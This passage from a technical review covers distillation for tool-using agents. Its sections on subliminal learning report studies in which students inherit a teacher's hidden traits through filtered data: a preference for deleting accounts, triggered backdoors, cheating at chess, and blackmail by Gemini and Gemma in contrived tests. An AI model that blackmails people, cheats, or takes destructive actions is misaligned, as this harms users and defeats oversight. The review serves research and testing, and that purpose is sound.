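| Gemma | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

Qwen and Llama chose owls about 1% of the time before training, so the students of other families' teachers barely changed.

Starting the student from a different base than its teacher's makes this kind of transfer less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang and Anand, 2026) used families of research models and found transfer between models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures. The effect was sometimes much weaker when the teacher and student swapped roles.

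### An agent that learned to delete things

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), Dang, Xie and Younis tested whether an unsafe preference for certain tools can pass through harmless agent data. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right response, such as dealing with a spam account. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as recording the results of a load test. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, including "purge", "clean" and "discard". In three repeats, the filter kept 64, 245 and 127 of the 400 plans.

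The researchers trained the student, a fresh copy of the model, on the remaining plans. None of these plans showed a destructive action, although the list of available tools in each prompt still included destructive ones. The researchers then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks. In one, an account showed unusual login activity, and the student could delete the account, suspend it, flag it for review or look up more information. They recorded the student's first substantive action in each task, ignoring any preparation.

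| Teacher and student | Destructive first, before training | After training, average | Each of the three students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B to Llama 8B | 1.2% | 35.5% | 59.8%, 8.8%, 37.8% |
| Llama 8B to Llama 3B | 3.6% | 16.6% | 28.0%, 21.8%, 0.0% |
| Llama 3B to Llama 3B | 3.6% | 10.7% | 16.0%, 2.2%, 14.0% |
| Llama 3B to Llama 8B | 1.2% | 16.0% | 22.6%, 5.2%, 20.2% |
| Llama 8B to Qwen 7B | 16.2% | 25.5% | 35.4%, 3.6%, 37.4% |

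Larger Qwen models that learned from copies of themselves also showed the effect. The rate rose from 3.8% to 33.1% at 14 billion parameters and from 6.6% to 22.8% at 32 billion.

Part of the increase was unrelated to deletion, because a Llama 8B student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks also chose a destructive action first 16.4% of the time. All the fine-tuned teachers wrote very short plans, so their students learned to act immediately instead of investigating, and that first action was sometimes destructive. A better control was a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. Its student chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time.

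The researchers then let the tools actually run and gave the Llama 8B agents up to eight turns, with free use of read-only tools.

| What the student learned from | Destructive action first | Episode ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Teacher trained on random tasks | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Teacher trained on reversible actions | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Teacher trained to delete | 24.9% | 33.9% |

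When given time to investigate, the control students behaved almost like the untrained model, while the deletion teacher's student remained 20 points above the better control. This is the study's best evidence that the preference itself passed through the filtered data.

The evidence that the preference crossed model families is much weaker. The only cross-family pair was a Llama teacher with a Qwen student, though later papers cite the experiment as evidence of transfer between families. The Qwen student's preference rose by 9.3 points, less than the 15.2 points that the random-task teacher caused in Llama, and there was no control student based on Qwen. In a separate test with shell commands, Qwen's preference for one command rose from 0% to 45%, but this test had only 20 tasks and again no Qwen control. The tests in which tools ran used only Llama models.

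More filtering didn't help. A language model checked the plans for any hint of deletion and removed one out of 1,200, and the new students averaged 41.8%. The earlier filter may even have added a signal, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers'. The remaining tasks could therefore reveal something about the teacher even if every plan looked harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Qwen models inherited the preference even though the filter kept most of their data.

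### Training on the teacher's scores

A student can still take over its teacher's traits when it isn't trained on the teacher's text. Askin and colleagues compared SFT with two kinds of distillation that use the teacher's probabilities. They trained teachers to give harmful answers in one area, such as medical advice, then used each one to train a student from the same base model on harmless prompts. Two of the three methods use the teacher's text, and for those another model first removed any remaining harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful but coherent answers from Llama-3.1-8B students. The base model scored 6.7% and the teachers 83.3%.

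| Method | What the teacher supplies | Varied everyday prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | Scores for the student's own text | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Off-policy distillation | Text and full probabilities | 71.5 | About 30 |

The student became more misaligned with on-policy distillation than with SFT, even though it saw no text written by the teacher during on-policy distillation. Removing the student's own harmful answers before each update made no difference.

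The choice of prompts had a large effect on how much misalignment passed from teacher to student. The maths prompts transferred far less misalignment than the everyday prompts, even though the maths set was more than six times as large. Students misbehaved most on the kinds of task their teacher had been bad at, even when another model had written the text. Narrow tool-use tasks with checkable answers may also transfer less misalignment, as the maths problems did, but the study didn't test them.

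### How small signals add up

Liu, Dong and colleagues explain how thousands of harmless-looking lists can change a student's preferences. For each list $r$, they calculate how much likelier it is under the owl prompt than under neutral ones. With a single neutral prompt, this gap is

$$G(r) = \log P(r \mid \text{owl prompt}) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt}).$$

If a list has a probability of 0.0012 with the owl prompt and 0.0010 without it, the gap in natural log probability is 0.18. Some of the teacher's lists have a negative gap, but the average can't be negative, because the teacher writes more of the lists that the owl prompt makes more likely.

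A single list's gap only weakly predicted its effect on the student in one training step, with a correlation of 0.05 to 0.27. When the researchers grouped lists by their gaps and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. Small effects in the same direction had added up, while unrelated ones had partly cancelled out. Qwen and Gemma students with teachers from other model families also moved towards owls at first, but then drifted back.

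This account led to a method that limits the effect by penalizing the student during training whenever it moves too far along the direction of the trait. For Qwen, the penalty cut malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% without hurting the student's accuracy on the number task. But the method needs a prompt that produces the trait, so the builder has to know which trait to look for.

### Skills and hidden triggers

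*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that a skill can pass this way, as well as simple preferences. The researchers trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then had it write 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions, leaving out anything about counting or spelling. A student from the same base model, trained on these answers, improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, and to 59.8% when training changed only the attention layers of both models, which relate tokens to one another. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. The skill did not pass to Nemotron, which has a different base and scored 9.5% against 9.3% for its control.

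The letter-counting result also limits the theory in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed shift in the model's internal activity that produces the trait. Dubiński and colleagues tuned such a vector directly for letter counting. It reached 48.8% accuracy but failed completely on counts above those in its training data, where the best student got 11.1% right.

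A student can inherit a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. One teacher learned to answer in French when a prompt included a female name, then wrote lists of numbers. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on other prompts. A student trained on sampled text alone needed 4.5 million lists and peaked at 17.0%. In another experiment, students trained on number probabilities from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%.

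Other studies also found that triggered behaviour transfers poorly through text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), students inherited little of a teacher's triggered refusals when trained on its sampled text, but could inherit substantially more when trained on its raw output scores. Dang, Xie and Younis trained a teacher to delete only after a trigger phrase. Its students did not inherit this behaviour, though the teacher had only partly learned the rule. Because open tool-use datasets usually contain only text, hidden triggers are probably a smaller risk than general tendencies.

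### Teachers that nobody made to misbehave

The teachers described so far had an unusual trait that came from their instructions or training. Builders of real datasets use ordinary models as teachers, often with a student from another model family. For example, Qwen3-8B was trained on data from GLM-4.7.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines three unwanted traits in Gemini. The model sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, blackmailed people in a contrived test, and became distressed when users repeatedly called it wrong. The researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's open data, varying only the answers, which came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1 or the two models that had written the original Olmo data.

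Date confusion and blackmail appeared after training on Gemini's answers but not after training on the Olmo answers. With the named teachers, a student's scores on these two traits broadly followed its teacher's. Distress depended more on which prompts were used than on the teacher.

The researchers then looked for the responsible records. Deleting the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date had almost no effect on date confusion, but replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed it. The same was true of blackmail and 540 role-play prompts. After a deletion, the student probably generalises from the teacher's other answers, while replacement answers train it to behave differently.

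Arthur Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* repeats the experiment across model families, using open-weight models and 20,000 prompts. Gemma 4 blackmailed someone in nearly every run of the test. Training on Gemma's answers raised the blackmail rate of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super from 4.7% to 25.8%. The rate was 26.2% when the role-play prompts were deleted from the training data, but 8.7% when a Qwen model answered those prompts instead of Gemma. The behaviour did not always transfer, as a small Qwen base model trained on Gemma's answers blackmailed someone in at most 1% of runs.

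Conmy also trained a small Llama model on answers by Qwen3.5-9B, which often denies documented facts about China. The student denied about 35% of these facts, up from about 1%, even though a classifier had found only four China-related records, which were removed. Early follow-up work suggests that this could be ordinary generalisation from wider political content. Adding 660 China-related questions with honest answers from another model lowered the rate to about 5%.

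A narrower dataset may pass on less of the teacher's behaviour. According to the security company Penligent, the company CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve another model's financial reasoning and saw no significant transfer of the teacher's tendency to answer selectively on sensitive topics.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested transfer between model families with more control. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people for the sake of its goals and another to avoid them. Both copies answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the questions both answered correctly. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided harm in 28.1% of test scenarios after training on the harm-accepting teacher's answers, and in 51.5% after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the difference. Granite showed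 little difference, however, when the teachers were Mistral models.

The effect also appeared in tool use. When a harmful tool had a name that made the harm obvious, students of the harm-accepting teacher chose it more often, but results were less consistent when the name sounded harmless.

These results are consistent with the failed owl transfers. Lists of numbers contain almost nothing that a student from another model family can use, whereas explanations in ordinary language involve many word choices that have much the same meaning across models. The two Qwen teachers' word choices would have differed at only about 2% of positions, but excluding those positions from training removed between 28% and 64% of the difference between their students. Tool-use trajectories contain both kinds of material, so the reasoning and replies to users are more likely than order numbers to pass on the teacher's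 traits.

### Whether refusals carry over

Anthropic says models distilled from Claude are unlikely to keep its safeguards. But if unwanted traits can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data, the tendency to refuse harmful requests might pass too.

The evidence mostly supports Anthropic. In Tang and Yen's study, Qwen3-32B complied with 4.5% of harmful requests on one benchmark, while a Qwen2.5-7B student trained on its answers complied with 21%. The training data contained no harmful requests, so the student had no refusals to copy. Tang and Yen also found no consistent difference in refusals between students of their harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers, but this is weak evidence about inheritance because the teachers refused at almost the same rate.

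Good behaviour can sometimes pass from teacher to student through harmless data. Askin and colleagues trained students to misbehave, then restored them almost to normal by training them on a well-behaved teacher's answers to everyday prompts. Those students shared the teacher's base and had received extensive safety training earlier, so the new data may have restored behaviour they had already learned.

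Developers can also easily teach refusals directly, by including harmful requests in the prompts and training the student on the teacher's refusals. Conmy's 660 honest answers suggest that a fairly small set can have a large effect. Tool-use datasets rarely include harmful requests, so a student's safeguards depend mainly on its earlier training and on what the developer adds afterwards.

Adding safety data can also make a student less safe. Supervised training on a safety dataset raised the Qwen student's compliance with harmful requests from 21% to 60%. Preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, lowered it to 7%. Preference training also made students of the harm-accepting teacher more cautious, but still less cautious than students of the unmodified teacher.

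### Tests before release

Inspecting the records can't rule out inherited traits, so a builder also has to test the student's behaviour. For the order assistant, a useful test could be a simulated shop in which the model is told of suspicious activity on a customer's account and has tools to flag, suspend or delete the account. The builder should run the same tasks on the teacher, the student before and after training, and a control student trained on another teacher's answers to the same prompts. Without the control, a general effect of fine-tuning can look like an inherited preference, as it did with Llama's short plans.

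Testing one trained student isn't enough, since results for the three Llama 8B students in the deletion experiment ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. Small tests also miss rare behaviour. If a student does nothing destructive in 300 independent tasks, its true rate could still be about 1%, or about 10,000 incidents in a million similar conversations.

The tests should use the harness the model will run in and a few other prompt formats. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes how a trait can remain in a student's weights without showing in its behaviour outside its training context. In a chain of students that each learned from the one before, internal traces of the trait dropped sharply at first, then faded slowly over nine more generations. Testing only the immediate teacher may therefore miss a trait that came from an earlier one.

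If the tests reveal a trait, replacing the teacher's answers on related prompts is a better first remedy than deleting them. This is affordable to try. In Conmy's study of distress, generating 20,000 answers cost about $3 and training on them about $30, excluding filtering.

Looking for unknown traits is harder. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the changes in a student's weights after training on several datasets by the same teacher. The tasks differ between datasets but the trait stays the same, so the changes they have in common can reveal it. The method recovered animal preferences that had not been specified in advance, but it assumes that the teacher and student share a base model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that comparing a model's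 internal activity before and after training can reveal the subject of narrow training data. A broad mixture of tool-use tasks would probably leave less distinct traces.

Behavioural tests are least likely to catch a trait when nobody has thought to include its trigger. The students that learned to answer in French did so only when the prompt contained a female name, so a test set with only male names would not have revealed the behaviour.

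## Training tool use with less help from a frontier model

A builder can rely less on a frontier teacher by checking a weaker teacher's work more carefully, training the student on its own attempts, or using records of what people did. Most of these methods replace a closed model with an open-weight one and still need a model stronger than the student. Reinforcement learning (RL) can work without a teacher, but only if the student already solves some of the tasks.

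### An open-weight teacher with stricter checks

Crouse and colleagues generated all the data for their method, DiGiT-TC, with GPT-OSS-120B, which they describe as a non-frontier model. The model writes a chain of tool calls, then a matching request. The main check is back-translation, in which a model given only the request must produce the same final calls.

They also make the requests less explicit than the calls. For example, if the chain looks up a film's showtimes and then books a ticket, software picks the lookup as a hidden step. The user asks only for a ticket, and the student has to work out that it needs the showtimes first. Another check drops requests that just list the details in the order of the calls.

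The finished set has 5,000 training examples, each made of up to ten conversations joined together. The table compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on this set and on data from other projects. MAS is a comparison set from the ToolACE-MT project. Scores are percentages on the multi-turn parts of BFCL and ACEBench (another test of tool calls) and on τ-bench's two simulated help desks.

| Training data | Teacher | BFCL | ACEBench | Retail | Airline |
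|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 9.3 | 24.0 | 6.1 | 26.0 |
| ToolACE-MT | GPT-4o | 40.3 | 51.0 | 25.2 | 16.0 |
| MAS | GPT-4o | 31.4 | 48.0 | 21.7 | 10.0 |
| DiGiT-TC | GPT-OSS-120B | 35.5 | 46.0 | 14.7 | 23.0 |
| ToolWeave | GPT-OSS | 25.0 | — | — | — |

On BFCL, students trained on the two GPT-4o datasets score 9 points apart, and those trained on the two GPT-OSS datasets score more than 10 apart, so how the data is generated seems to matter at least as much as which teacher is used. But the students trained on GPT-4o data did clearly better on the retail tasks. Crouse and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's greater strength explains part of ToolACE-MT's lead, but they didn't test this by running their own method with GPT-4o. All three datasets tested on the airline tasks made the student worse at them.

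A smaller experiment, with 2,000 examples per run, tested the effect of removing individual steps. The full method scored 28.5% on BFCL. The score fell to 25.4% without back-translation, 24.5% without hidden steps, and 23.8% without simulated mistakes by users and tools. Replacing the teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, with the 20-billion-parameter version, which can run on a consumer laptop, gave 26.4%, a smaller drop than removing any one of these steps.

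DiGiT-TC needs no closed service, but an OpenAI model still wrote all of its data. The choice of student model can matter more than the data. Without further training, Qwen3-8B scored 37.0% on the same BFCL test, higher than the DiGiT-TC student.

### Turning ordinary text into trajectories

Manuals, help pages and guides already describe many multi-step procedures. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, sampled about 250,000 passages from a web corpus and found that around 14% contained such a procedure. Their method, GEM, turns these passages into tool-use data.

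A model extracts the steps and designs a tool for each one. GLM-4.6 then writes the whole conversation in one pass, including the user's messages and the tools' replies, and a further stage makes it harder and more varied. In one example, a passage about photo editing became a set of editing tools with a rule that text must be between 8 and 96 points. When the user asks for a larger size, the assistant refuses and offers one that the rule allows. Software checks the format of the calls, and Qwen3-32B rejects conversations in which a call's argument has no basis in the earlier messages.

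The trajectories are long, averaging 46 messages and 16.3 tool calls. Training on 10,000 of them raised Qwen3-8B from 18.0% to 30.3% on BFCL's multi-turn problems and Qwen3-32B from 28.4% to 44.9%. Training on 50,000 Toucan trajectories brought the two models to 21.9% and 35.0% on the same problems. BFCL scores depend so much on the test set-up that only comparisons within a paper are safe. The same untrained Qwen3-8B got 37.0% in the DiGiT-TC table, so the scores there aren't comparable with these.

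Xu, Li and colleagues then trained a Qwen3-8B model on the 10,000 trajectories as a replacement writer. From a passage, it generates the tools and the conversation in one go. The table compares students trained on 10,000 trajectories from each writer. The help-desk scores are averages over four attempts.

| Writer | Source of text | BFCL multi-turn | Retail help desk | Airline help desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
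| No training | — | 18.0 | 38.2 | 13.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | Web corpus | 30.3 | 44.5 | 22.0 |
| Trained 8B writer | Web corpus | 28.4 | 42.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained 8B writer | wikiHow | 28.5 | 39.7 | 25.0 |

The small writer is nearly as good as GLM-4.6, and it also works on wikiHow guides, which weren't in its training data. But a builder saves money only after paying for the first 10,000 trajectories, and 10,000 were already enough for the students tested. The paper doesn't test whether several hundred thousand trajectories from the small writer would produce a better student. The small writer learned by imitating GLM-4.6, so its output isn't independent of that model, and a dataset card should name both.

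The extra step that makes conversations harder helped the larger student much more than the smaller one. Without it, the 32B student scored 32.5% and the 8B student 26.0%. Writing down a procedure from a web page is fairly easy, but making it difficult enough to teach a good model may still require a strong teacher.

### Why reinforcement learning needs some early success

RL needs no example trajectories from a teacher. Raoof and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using RL, with and without SFT first, and compared the results on the three benchmarks from their teacher comparison.

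| Training | SWE-bench Verified sample | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| RL only | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| SFT only | 23.7 | 14.8 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 35.7 | 16.0 | 13.5 | 21.7 |

RL raised the average by less than one point when applied to the untrained model and by 6.6 points when applied after SFT. The SFT data were GLM-4.7's solutions to SWE-smith's synthetic bugs, so the best result still came from a model first trained on a teacher's output.

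RL usually has a model attempt each task several times and compares the scores. In one common method, GRPO, the training signal for attempt $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, $\bar{R}$ is the average for the group and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation. Attempts with positive values become more likely and those with negative values less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. The algorithm that Raoof and colleagues used also compares attempts with one another, so it has the same problem.

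With a success rate of $p$ and $G$ independent attempts, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G.$$

Qwen3-8B scores 1.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. At that success rate, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is about 11%. At 6.7%, its score after SFT, the chance is 43%. Real training tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are only a guide, but they show that a modest amount of SFT can make RL several times more productive.

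Partial credit also helps. *ASTRA* divides each task into sub-tasks and calculates the reward from the share $r$ that the model solves and the number it solves per tool call, $p$:

$$R = \frac{2pr}{p + r}.$$

On a four-part task, an attempt that makes four calls gets 0.5 if it solves two parts and 0.25 if it solves one. A group containing both attempts therefore provides a signal even though neither finished the task. Training collapsed when the researchers rewarded either term alone. With only $r$, the model made more and more calls, and with only $p$, it almost stopped using tools.

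ASTRA's 32B model rose from 47.9% on BFCL's multi-turn problems to 52.1% after SFT and 64.3% after RL, so RL produced about three quarters of the gain. But the researchers used GLM-4.6 by default to produce both the SFT data and the RL environments, and they didn't test RL without SFT.

RL can also fail for reasons other than a lack of early success. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 300 BFCL questions.

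| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| RL only | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| SFT only | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| SFT, then RL | 17.3 | 0.0 |
| RL alternating with SFT on failed questions | 20.0 | 23.3 |

Both models got worse with RL alone, and Qwen3-1.7B collapsed even after SFT. The researchers blame the special tokens that start a tool call and end a turn. RL made these tokens so likely that the model opened a call and immediately ended its turn. Qwen2.5-1.5B did about as well after RL as before in a test with a different tool-call format, so it hadn't lost the underlying ability.

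Alternating RL with short periods of SFT prevented the collapse in both models. The SFT trained on correct solutions to the questions on which every attempt had failed. A benchmark with reference answers already includes these solutions, so this approach doesn't necessarily need a teacher. For new tasks, somebody has to write them. The models also became worse at simple calls in unfamiliar formats.

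### Building tasks from the student's failures

A student model that already succeeds fairly often can improve through RL without imitation. Wang and colleagues' system, SENTINEL, writes new tasks based on the student's failures. They started with a model that solved about two thirds of the help-desk tasks. After every 12 batches of attempts, the system reviews a sample of failures and successes and adds up to ten new tasks. It uses the successes to identify skills that need no more practice.

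If the student often fails to ask the customer to confirm a change, new tasks require confirmation. Early in training, the student left out necessary tool calls. Later, it more often broke rules about when to make them.

The benefit of targeted tasks was largest when the student had already had SFT.

| Starting model | Before RL | RL on general tasks | RL on targeted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 66.4 | 69.0 | 74.9 |
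| The same model after SFT | 74.3 | 68.1 | 78.1 |

Targeted RL without SFT did slightly better than SFT alone, which used 2,872 trajectories. General RL after SFT made the model worse, possibly because the model repeated tool calls or exploited weaknesses in the reward. So doing SFT first doesn't guarantee that RL will improve the model, and choosing better tasks can sometimes replace teacher trajectories.

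SENTINEL still needs other models. Qwen3-235B, which is far larger than the student, plays the customer, and the paper doesn't name the model that analyses failures and writes tasks.

Park, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents*, trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer questions with a search tool, using RL alone and existing question sets. Its average score over four sets rose from 19.5% to 23.5%. The model is the same size as the one that collapsed in Hao and colleagues' test, but it had a single tool and a better starting score. This stage of training used no teacher, but the starting model may already owe some of its ability to a larger one, since Park and colleagues cite Qwen3's technical report as an example of distillation in standard post-training.

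### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation combines the student's own attempts with a teacher's probabilities for the next token at every position. A common objective, which *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) uses for agents that work over many turns, is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_j \sum_v p_\theta(v \mid x_{<j}) \log \frac{p_\theta(v \mid x_{<j})}{q(v \mid x_{<j})}\right].$$

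Here $p_\theta$ is the student's probability, $q$ is the teacher's, and $x$ is the text the student wrote. The sum over $j$ covers only the student's tokens, not the tools' output. The loss is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities everywhere.

Suppose the order assistant is about to choose a tool. The student gives `list_orders` a probability of 0.6 and `get_order` 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at this position is $0.6 \ln 6 + 0.4 \ln(0.4/0.9)$, or about 0.75, and training moves the student towards `get_order`. RL would produce only one score, at the end of the conversation. As *ToolOPD* (2026) points out, a few tool decisions usually determine the result of a long task, and a single score doesn't show which ones.

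Another weakness of SFT on a teacher's trajectories is that the student trains only on situations the teacher reached, so a mistake may lead it to a situation it was not trained on. In on-policy distillation, the teacher also gives feedback on the situations that follow the student's own mistakes.

The teacher has to score text that another model wrote, which rules out most closed services. Partial probabilities are of limited help. *When Top-K Misses the Decision* (2026) examines a teacher service that returns probabilities for only the 32 most likely tokens. If the student gives a high probability to a tool name outside that list, the loss provides no direct signal to lower that probability, even though this is where the student most needs correcting. Builders therefore mostly use open-weight teachers that share the student's tokenizer.

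*ATOD* (2026) notes that students learn quickly through on-policy distillation, but their performance can level off near the teacher's ability, and the method can discourage better solutions that the teacher wouldn't have chosen. Many projects therefore use it before RL. On-policy distillation can also pass on the teacher's behaviour, including misalignment in Askin and colleagues' experiments.

### Checking a tool call before it runs

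In ordinary on-policy distillation, the teacher gives feedback after the tools have run. If the student looks up the wrong order, for example, the rest of the conversation contains the wrong delivery date. Park and colleagues designed Persistent Teacher Anchoring (PTA) to correct such calls before they reach the tool.

The student writes a short piece of text, and the teacher checks each token in order. A token stays if it is among the teacher's most likely choices. Otherwise, the teacher's first choice replaces it, and the student continues from there. The harness runs a tool call only after the teacher has checked the whole turn. The student then learns to match the teacher's probabilities on the resulting text before being trained with RL.

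The researchers tested PTA on web-style search and on a tool for zooming in on images. The teachers were Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, and the students had about 2 billion. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the benchmarks for each tool.

| Test | Untrained | RL only | On-policy distillation, then RL | PTA, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, average attempt | 19.5 | 23.5 | 23.3 | 24.5 |
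| Search, best of four | 30.8 | 32.7 | 32.1 | 34.6 |
| Images, average attempt | 58.7 | 61.9 | 58.3 | 63.6 |
| Images, best of four | 67.0 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 70.0 |

Ordinary on-policy distillation followed by RL did worse than RL alone on all four measures. PTA beat RL alone by only one to two points and needed an extra training stage with a large teacher running throughout. Each version was trained only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

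The teacher helped more on questions that need several connected searches. On MuSiQue, a set of such questions, the average score was 6.4% with RL alone and 10.9% with PTA and RL. On PopQA, which asks for single facts, RL alone scored slightly higher. A builder whose students perform short lookups may therefore gain little from a teacher if RL already works.

PTA's corrections to tool calls were rare but important. In the image test, they made up only 0.82% of the tokens the models wrote. When the researchers left the tool calls uncorrected but kept everything else, the pre-RL score on one benchmark fell from 61.1% to 50.0%, below the score with ordinary distillation. However, the student gets no practice recovering from the mistakes the teacher prevents, at least until RL begins.

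### Text-only versions for closed teachers

Some methods use the student's own attempts but need only text from the teacher. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers this approach for general text. *SODA* (2026) describes a version in which a second model learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and the student gets a reward for answers that score well.

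For web agents, *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* has the teacher edit the student's failures. The student first trains on successful teacher demonstrations, then attempts the tasks itself. For each failure, the teacher finds the first serious mistake and rewrites the reasoning and actions from that point in the student's style. In ordinary corrections, the action that fixes the mistake accounts for only a few percent of the loss, so most of the training would go into copying the teacher's wording.

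The resulting students scored 5.5 to 10.7 points higher than those trained with demonstrations alone, RL or ordinary teacher edits. This method uses a closed teacher more efficiently, but it still needs one for the demonstrations and the corrections, and the provider's terms apply to both.

### Human demonstrations and records of real use

People can also provide the examples. Mind2Web, an open dataset for web agents, has more than 2,000 tasks that people demonstrated on 137 websites. Human demonstration datasets are much smaller than the large synthetic ones, mainly because human work is expensive. They also tend to record what people clicked and typed but not why. If a builder has a model fill in the reasoning, the dataset again includes text written by a teacher model.

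Human-written questions are easier to find than human-written solutions. Two of the best task sources for OpenThoughts-Agent were Stack Exchange forums, perhaps because people post real problems there. GLM-4.7 solved those tasks, but a student model could instead train on them with RL if someone built the environments and tests.

The permission a builder needs depends on how the material came about:

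- Paid demonstrators can agree in advance to the recording, its publication and its use in training. They should work with invented accounts, so that no private information gets into the tool replies.
- People who post on public forums accept the site's terms. Stack Exchange posts have a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution, so a dataset should keep links to the originals.
- Customers who contact a help desk haven't agreed to appear in a public dataset. Their messages and the database's replies can contain names, addresses and purchases.

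Customer records are the most realistic source and the hardest to publish. Under EU data protection law, a company needs a legal basis to use them, and publication is a different purpose from answering the customer. A request for consent should therefore cover both training and publication. A customer can withdraw consent later, but the company can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Replacing names and order numbers reduces the risk if the same replacements are used in the tool calls and the replies.

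A customer's consent also doesn't cover the model provider's rights. If Claude or GPT answered the customer, the record contains a closed model's output, which the company's contract with the provider may forbid using to train a competing model. With the customers' permission, the company could keep only their requests and have the student or an open-weight model solve them again.

### What each route still takes from a stronger model

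The table covers the versions tested above. "Closed model" refers only to direct use of one during the project. The table does not cover any influence a closed model may have had on an open-weight teacher or on the student's starting weights.

| Route | What still comes from another model | Closed model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight teacher with strict checks (DiGiT-TC) | All requests, calls and tool replies, from GPT-OSS-120B | No |
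| Text turned into trajectories (GEM) | The first 10,000 trajectories, from GLM-4.6, which also shape the small writer's later output | No |
| SFT, then RL (OpenThoughts-Agent) | Trajectories for the SFT stage, from GLM-4.7 | No |
| RL on targeted tasks (SENTINEL) | Simulated customers, analysis of failures and new tasks | Unclear, because the paper doesn't name every model |
| RL alone on existing questions | Nothing during RL | No |
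| On-policy distillation, including PTA | Token probabilities throughout the distillation stage, from a larger open-weight model | No |
| Edited failures for web agents | Demonstrations and corrections | Yes, in the version designed for closed teachers |
| Human demonstrations | Nothing, unless a model adds reasoning or imitates the tools | No |
| Records of real use | The assistant's replies, if a model wrote them | Only if the builder keeps a closed model's replies |
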